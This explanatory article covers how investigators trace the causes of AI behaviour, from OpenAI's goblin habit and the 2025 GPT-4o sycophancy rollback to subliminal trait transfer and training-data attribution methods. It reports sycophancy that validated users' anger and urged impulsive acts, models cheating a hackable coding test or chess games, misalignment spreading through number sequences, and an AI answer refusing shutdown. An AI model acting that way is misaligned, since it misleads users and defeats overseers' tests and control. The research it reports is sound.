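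Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt telling the model never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it. A similar patch would have made the refund chatbot say "30 days" without changing what it had learned. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

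### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit, OpenAI would have to train the model again without it. Two runs would start from the same saved weights and use the same data and settings, but only one would include the reward. The team would then count mentions of goblins in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. Because training results vary by chance, it would need several runs of each kind. If mentions rose only in the runs with the reward, that would show the reward caused the habit. To separate direct spread from the feedback loop, the team would also have to compare runs that reuse the model's own answers as training data with runs that don't, which makes four kinds of run in all. OpenAI reports no retraining of this sort, which would be very expensive for a leading model.

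Training experiments are much cheaper to run on small models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two open-weight models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. One of their training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained under three prompts in turn, goblins appeared in an average of 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. This suggests that a habit learned in one setting can remain almost entirely limited to that setting.

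The result changed when the team first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. After the same second round of training, goblins appeared in 72.8% of answers under the training prompt and 68.0% under other prompts. The first round alone had put goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, so the second round added about 22 percentage points there, compared with almost nothing when used on its own. This loosely fits a version of the goblin story in which recycled data first made creatures part of the model's ordinary style, and rewards in the Nerdy setting then strengthened them everywhere. The fit is loose because the team taught the habit with examples instead of rewards.

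Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default persona which influences its answers under every prompt, and that training under one prompt affects behaviour under others when it changes this persona. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the more a habit trained under that prompt stayed confined to it (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). They also ran one reinforcement learning experiment, using coding problems with a test that the model could cheat and a system prompt calling it an expert Python programmer. The model learned to cheat on about half the problems, and did so just as often under a prompt that forbade cheating. This shows that a habit learned through reinforcement learning can spread to other prompts even if the model had no earlier training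 in that habit.

Their remedy penalises changes in how the model answers without a system prompt while it learns something under a particular one. In one test, they trained the smaller model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use the penalty without knowing in advance which habit might spread.

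### The GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to explain a more serious habit and was less sure of the cause. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

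The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI mainly suspected a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. It called all this an early assessment.

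Testing for a problem that appears only when several changes are combined takes many training runs. Three changes give eight possible versions of the model, counting those with none and all of them, and each additional change doubles the number. OpenAI said that its updates often combine many minor adjustments, so training every version was not feasible. It could still have trained the full update with one change left out each time, which takes only one extra run per change.

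The tests before launch wrongly favoured the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide launches measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because people tend to like a sycophantic model, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped to train the update were also among the measures used to judge it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

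Expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, although sycophancy was not on their list of checks. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper's reporters much the same, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the model anyway, trusting its metrics over the testers, and later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

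Rolling back the model ended the immediate harm and didn't require knowing which change had caused it. Finding the cause was harder than with the goblins, partly because no particular word identifies flattery. An engineer can search millions of training answers for "goblin" in minutes, but has to judge whether "great question, you're right to be angry" is kind, accurate or sycophantic, which may depend on the conversation.

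### Traits that leave no words behind

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Nature*, summarises the experiments. The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had this "teacher" generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal or tree, the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, while a student whose teacher had no favourite gave that same answer 12% of the time.

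The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher was a misaligned model that gave malicious answers, and its student began giving harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data. The transfer worked mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

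Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful references. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait. Hickok's objection is reasonable for code or prose, where an allusion is easy to miss, but less convincing for the number experiments, which leave very little room for an allusion to owls.

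Later work helps explain how the numbers transmit a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a prompt about loving cats shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, which also represents cats if the student is the same model. When the team removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. This also explains why transfer sometimes fails. In one model, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no direction strong enough to change its answers, and students did not pick them up. Other models represent the same ideas differently, so the shift has little effect on them.

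Researchers still disagree about how much this matters for a large developer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point out that the open-model experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect vanished. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Blank and colleagues likewise saw traits transfer only with LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same limit.

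Within that limit, traits other than a favourite animal can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, a follow-up that shares authors with the original study, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) again used LoRA to transfer a skill, a conditional habit and a tendency to cheat.

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% of counts correct | 27.3% before training |
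| Replied in French if the prompt contained a female name | 90,000 number sequences | French replies to 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0% with male names |
| Cheated at chess against a computer | 100,000 number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French habit would be particularly hard to trace, since a tester who never used a female name would miss it. But in the last two experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the finished text. Only the letter-counting student learned from ordinary text, which is normally all a developer gets when it buys or scrapes another model's answers.

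These results show a limit to the kind of data cleaning OpenAI did after the goblins. Deleting every example with a creature word removes the visible habit from the data, but a model with the habit may have written some of the remaining examples. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested what happens when the tokens that reveal a hidden trait are banned. They prompted models to have a favourite animal or an emotion and asked them to continue lists of numbers, symbols or code. Then they banned the character whose frequency the trait had raised most. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, another character became unusually common in its place. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a model told to love snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly, and after they banned the name and its first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

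Under the widest ban they tested, a student still learned about a quarter as much. Their other result is somewhat encouraging for habits like the goblins. When they trained the preference into the teacher instead of prompting it, the trait mostly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely, and banning that fragment stopped the student from picking it up. OpenAI's goblins also came from training, though by a different method and in a far larger model.

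If the text gives no clue, an investigator has to look at what the text does to a model. Influence functions estimate this for individual training examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares whole datasets, using a method that doesn't require anyone to know the trait beforehand. The researchers take several datasets on different tasks from one teacher model, train a fresh copy of the same model on each, and record how the weights change. The skills needed vary between tasks, but a trait that runs through all the teacher's output should change the weights in much the same way every time, so the method looks for the most consistent change. Exaggerating that change can make the trait visible. In tests where the trait was a preference for an animal, the altered model started mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions.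 The researchers could then subtract the change with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The calculation always finds some consistent change, whether or not there is a hidden trait, so a person still has to check how that change affects the model's behaviour. It also requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher, so a developer with fine-tuning examples from five unnamed models could not use it.

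## Estimating which training examples mattered

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it knew which word to search for and had a reward it suspected. Without such leads, an investigator can still ask, for each training example, how the model would behave if training had left that example out. Methods for estimating the answer are called training data attribution.

The direct way to measure how much a training example mattered is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. Suppose the refund chatbot's fine-tuning data contains 50,000 conversations and each fine-tuning run takes an hour. Testing every conversation would take more than five years, and pretraining data can contain billions of documents. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids this retraining by adapting the influence function, an old statistical tool, to estimate the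 effect of removing an example.

### The influence function

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts an example z. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how fast the loss on z rises as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss, or how fast its gradient changes as the weights change. In directions where the curvature is high, moving the weights away from their trained values raises the average loss quickly.

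The derivation has three steps:

1. At the best weights, θ̂, the pulls of all n examples cancel out, so the average gradient is zero.
2. Removing z takes away its share of that average, which leaves an imbalance of −∇L(z, θ̂)/n.
3. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the average gradient by about HΔ. The balance returns when HΔ equals ∇L(z, θ̂)/n.

Solving for Δ gives the estimated change in the weights:

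Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, trained to be close to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The best θ is the mean, 4. For the training example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, the curvature is 1 and n is 4, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

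The prediction falls short because the formula measures the curvature with the 10 still in the data. It therefore divides the pull of 6 by four, but only three examples remain after the removal, so the correct size of the change is 6/3 = 2. With a million numbers, the relative error would be one part in a million. The error is larger when many examples are removed at once. If both the 3 and the 10 are removed, the formula predicts a change of 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25, half the true change of −2.5.

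An investigator usually cares about behaviour more than weights, so the last step is to choose a measurement f, such as the log-probability that the chatbot answers "60 days". The estimated effect of removing z is then:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

An example has a large effect if it pulls the weights in a direction that affects f and the rest of the data only weakly constrains them in that direction. Examples that the model predicts badly, like the 10, also tend to have more influence. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn, retrained the classifier, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

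The formula assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training reaches it. Large language models meet neither assumption, because many sets of weights are equally good and developers usually stop training early. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the formula then estimates only what would happen if someone pushed the finished model slightly towards or away from one example, while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. This is different from the effect of training without the example. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, so an example that helped to start a behaviour early on could get a low score.

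### The main methods

For a language model, H is the hard part of the formula because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the stages of the network as independent, which splits H into one block per stage. It then assumes that the activations entering a stage are unrelated to the gradients at its output, so two much smaller matrices can replace each block. For a stage with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. A final correction measures how much the gradients actually vary along the main directions of those matrices.

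EK-FAC has to fit the curvature only once per model, but every candidate document still needs its own gradient, and the team could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 highest-scoring texts shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One said that an Israeli coalition government had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the highest-scoring text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. These scores covered only pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models that a developer has pretrained and then fine-tuned.

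Gradient tracing avoids the curvature matrix by following the training run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn, which adds up how much the loss on a query changed each time training used a given example. If a step that used one old transcript cut the loss on "you have 60 days" from 3.20 to 3.17, for instance, the transcript would get a credit of 0.03. In practice, each step uses a whole batch of examples, so TracIn estimates the credit from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

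score = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

Here q is the query, θₖ the weights at checkpoint k, and ηₖ the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The product is large and positive when training on the example and training on the query would move the weights in similar directions. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the theory behind TracIn unrealistically assumes that each step uses one example and plain gradient descent. The score also omits an example's indirect effects on later training, although an example used early changes the starting point of every later step.

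Unrolled methods include those knock-on effects. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the whole training run as one calculation in which every example has an importance of 1, and an importance of 0 would leave it out. Their method works backwards from the finished model. At each training step, it reloads the weights and the batch, then calculates how a slight change in each example's importance at that step would have affected the final behaviour. Adding up these effects across all steps gives the metagradient, the exact rate at which the behaviour changes with each example's importance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

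MAGIC computes the rate exactly but still extends it in a straight line, so it would also predict −1.5 for the four numbers. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, this was much less than EK-FAC needed. But a hundred queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, while EK-FAC's total would barely rise. MAGIC also needs training to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in an example's importance don't cause large swings in the result, so many standard training routines have to be adjusted first.

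*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its training data, which is public. The tool doesn't estimate how much the matching text influenced the answer. It sorts every position in the data beforehand by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the least common combinations of words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their words match the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, searching 4.6 trillion tokens took an average of 4.46 seconds.

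| Method | What the investigator needs | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | The final weights and the candidate examples | Fitting the curvature once, then one gradient per example | Estimated effect of pushing the finished model towards or away from each example |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints, the learning rates and the candidate examples | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | How much training on each example lowered the loss on the query |
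| MAGIC | A training run that the developer can replay exactly | 3 to 5 training runs per query | Predicted behaviour after removing any set of examples |
| OLMoTrace | The complete training text, but no weights | A few seconds per answer, once the text is indexed | Passages that match the answer word for word |

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a passage about the singer Celine Dion, where one of the matches is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Many biographies of Dion probably contain a sentence like this, and a model could have learned to write it from any of them, so deleting the matching document might not change the answer.

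A training document can also influence an output without matching its text, because the two can contain the same information in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranks in the results.

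Gradient methods have become easier to run. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC and two other leading methods. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using only four GPUs. But each dattri-LLM speed test scored just 512 sequences, about 260,000 tokens in total, and OLMo's training data is about 18 million times larger. Scoring a whole fine-tuning dataset is often realistic, but a search of pretraining data usually has to start with a sample or a keyword filter.

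### Checking the estimates by retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers remove a random portion of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and measure its loss on a query. They repeat this with many random subsets, then calculate the rank correlation between the losses the method predicted and the actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in the right order, while random guessing would score about 0.

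Because training results vary by chance, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only removing data could change the result. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B without a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, for the same reason that the prediction for the four numbers got worse when two of them were removed.

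The language models in those tests were already pretrained. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to models they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and found that it failed over a full run. In a model with 86 million weights, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which is more than ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another.

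MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million weights, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over four windows of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint. On the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when the team extended the window to 400 steps, although they also changed the batch size.

Even an accurate ranking applied only to the training run it came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks of text were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data were much more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among the most influential blocks in every run. When the team deleted them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the team deleted the same number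 of blocks at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may explain part of the effect. Deleting arithmetic written as computer code made little difference, and the model still solved 139 problems. An investigator of the refund chatbot would therefore have better evidence for blaming the old transcripts as a group than for blaming any one of them.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identified two other sources of error in methods that follow the training run. One is that most existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers almost always use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. They compared estimated scores with the true effect of skipping one example in one step and rerunning the rest of training. Accounting for AdamW raised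 the correlation between the two from 0.43 to 0.83 in one test on GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 in one on Llama 3.2 1B.

The other source of error is the straight-line approximation, which adds a small error at each step. These errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of steps still to come, so examples from early in training are the hardest to score. When the team made the learning rate for Llama 12 times higher, even the corrected method reached only 0.28.

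### What the top-ranked examples contain

LDS tests whether a method predicts the loss, but someone reading the ten highest-ranked examples also wants to know whether they are related to the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* for four grammatical patterns and for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact. For the queries that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the top ten examples came from the removed sentences.

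The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, found the pattern every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because the way they rescaled the scores favours short texts.

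They calculated these figures by scoring each example's influence on a correct sentence and an incorrect one, then taking the difference. For reflexives and one other pattern, scoring the correct sentence alone did not work well enough. The refund investigator could likewise subtract each transcript's influence on "you have 30 days" from its influence on "you have 60 days". This would remove much of the score that a transcript gets just for being about returns.

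A top-ranked example that lacks the property may still have mattered. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small models. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained. This lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern in every model, typically by about 12 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can apparently help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Similarly, a transcript about a generous warranty that never mentions returns could have helped teach the chatbot to promise 60 days.

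Different methods often rank the same training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately, while those that used different kinds agreed little. This pattern held across models, so it probably reflects what the methods measure. EK-FAC and a keyword search can therefore disagree without either having failed. Agreement between two gradient methods is only weak confirmation, because they share many approximations.

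### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

A query for a trait like sycophancy is hard to choose. If an investigator uses "great question, you're right to be angry", texts that share those words will tend to rank highly, whether or not they flatter anyone. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sentence with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait. The direction comes from a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or a sparse autoencoder (which splits activations into components that people can interpret). The influence function then estimates how each training example affects the model's activity in that direction.

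The team tested concept influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Half the examples in each of the four datasets were harmless. The team ranked the examples by score, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. On Qwen2.5-7B, the main test model, concept influence worked better than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets and took about as much compute.

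A simpler version measures only how strongly each example's own activations point in the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, and Kowal and colleagues found that such shortcuts were often about as good as ordinary influence functions. But because this version ignores what the model already does, it would give a high score to a flattering document even if the model already flattered people and had little to learn from it. Both versions also require someone to suspect a particular trait in advance.

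### From a ranking to a cause

A ranking identifies training examples that may have caused a behaviour, and retraining can test whether they did. Researchers have tried both removing the top-ranked examples and rewriting them, with very different results.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how fine-tuning teaches models to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. In four open-weight models, the researchers used EK-FAC to find the training examples that should most encourage or discourage declining, and intervened on 2.5% of the data at a time. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing the answers with refusals made the models decline more often, while replacing them with direct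 answers made the models decline less often. Both changes had much larger effects than rewriting random examples.

Rewriting examples answers a different question from removing them, because the new answers teach the model something that the old ones did not. A successful rewrite shows that changing those examples is a good way to change the behaviour, but not that the original answers caused it. Removal is the better test of cause, though a weak result is hard to interpret because the remaining data may teach the same habit. In Luo's experiment, pretraining may also have taught the models to decline such questions before fine-tuning began. Dai and colleagues removed a similar share of the data and saw clear effects, but they trained their models from scratch.

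Removal can also fail because whole documents are too large a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier attempt to trace toxic language in a small model with EK-FAC. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and penalised the worst during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

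Matlin and colleagues also warn that a pattern a reader notices among the top examples may not explain the model's behaviour. If the refund investigator's ranking is full of old transcripts, for example, the cause might be the 60-day policy, the friendly tone of that year's staff or something else the transcripts share. The following test would help to separate these:

1. Fine-tune the model again without any of the old transcripts that promise 60 days, including those with low scores, so that the remaining ones don't keep teaching the same answer.
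2. As a control, fine-tune it without an equal number of other transcripts of similar length and topic.
3. Fine-tune it on all the transcripts, but change "60 days" to "30 days" in the old ones.
4. Fine-tune it on the original data, then repeat all four versions with two other random seeds, using the same starting weights and data order for all the versions with a given seed.
5. Ask every model about returns many times, count how often it promises 60 days, and check that its other answers have not got worse.

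At an hour each, these 12 runs would take half a day. If the wrong promise becomes rarer without the old transcripts but not in the control, those transcripts contributed to it. If changing only the number reduces it just as much, the tone probably didn't cause the problem, and the firm can keep the rest of the transcripts. If the promise is just as common in all four versions, the cause may be outside the fine-tuning examples. A ranking of documents can't include a reward signal, so it could not have listed the Nerdy reward behind OpenAI's goblins.

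## Investigating a model that another company runs or has built into a product

Most of the methods described so far require something that only a model's developer or host has. Comparing server pools requires the host's logs, going back to an earlier version requires the old weights, and data attribution requires both the weights and the training examples. A company that rents a model, or buys a product that contains one, usually has only the answers it receives and whatever its suppliers choose to tell it.

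### One complaint and four companies

In the refund case, suppose the software firm took an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on customer-service conversations and pays a cloud host to run the result. A customer complains to the shop that the chatbot promised 60 days. The shop confirms that its policy page is correct and forwards a screenshot to the software firm. The firm sees no recent change in its system prompt or search tool, so it asks the host whether anything has changed on the servers. The host checks its deployments and finds no changes. The remaining possible cause is the original training, but the model's developer has never seen the fine-tuned version and has no contract with any of the others.

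| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The answer | The wording of the question | Whether the same answer comes back |
| Shop | Conversations, its policy pages and its own settings | The pages, the settings and its choice of supplier | Whether the fault began with a change to its pages |
| Software firm | The system prompt, the search results and the fine-tuning data | All of these, and its choice of host | The same prompt on another host, or on its own copy of the weights |
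| Cloud host | The serving software, the hardware and the request logs | Routing, numerical precision and default settings | The same weights on other hardware or software |
| Model developer | The pretraining data, the reward signals and the training records | The next version of the model | Retraining and data attribution |

The software firm can best narrow down the cause, because it can run the same weights in two places. Anthropic's 2025 faults showed that identical weights can give worse answers on one platform than on another. A firm that builds on a closed model can make this comparison only if the developer sells the model through more than one platform.

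Information also gets lost as the complaint is passed on. The screenshot shows the incorrect sentence, but not the page that the search tool fetched, the settings, or the request ID that the host would need to find the request in its logs.

A company may not explain a change even when the question is well documented. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 hosting companies its researchers monitored, and they asked some of the companies what had happened. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can change the serving software, the precision or the default prompt of such a model without changing the published weights, so customers can't assume that the model will stay the same because its weights are public.

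### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had the same problem with a much simpler model. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements from the patient's record. It was hard to investigate because it was proprietary, not because it was complex. Unlike most outsiders, though, hospitals had records of which patients went on to develop sepsis, so they could measure the model's accuracy without knowing how it worked.

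Researchers at the University of Michigan published a well-known check of this kind in 2021, and other health systems ran their own. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 in the validations cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

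These studies showed that the model often performed badly, but they could not establish why. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several possible reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect a suspicion the doctor already had. Epic had also tested the model against non-clinical outcome labels, and the model may not have suited hospitals unlike the ones it came from.

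Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. All four used the new version to trigger alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background, which let the researchers compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

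Local tuning makes the second version harder to trace in one respect, because the same name now refers to a different model at each site. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's alert threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The results also leave out some of the hardest cases, because Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Following that advice removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

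Epic was still sharing information informally, and Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two of its employees as the source for its own accuracy figures on the new version. Despite the published criticism, the old model also remained in use. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version for live predictions in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

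### A base model under another name

Users of a product may not know whose model it is built on. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 and described it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". VentureBeat reports that Anysphere didn't say in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

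A developer called Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and displays what passes through. One request contained the model's name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again. A name in a request is only a label, which Cursor could have changed at any time, but the company confirmed the connection to Kimi the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake.

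Moonshot said Cursor had used the model legitimately, through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's customers were therefore relying on three companies, but the announcement had named only one of them. VentureBeat also asked whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

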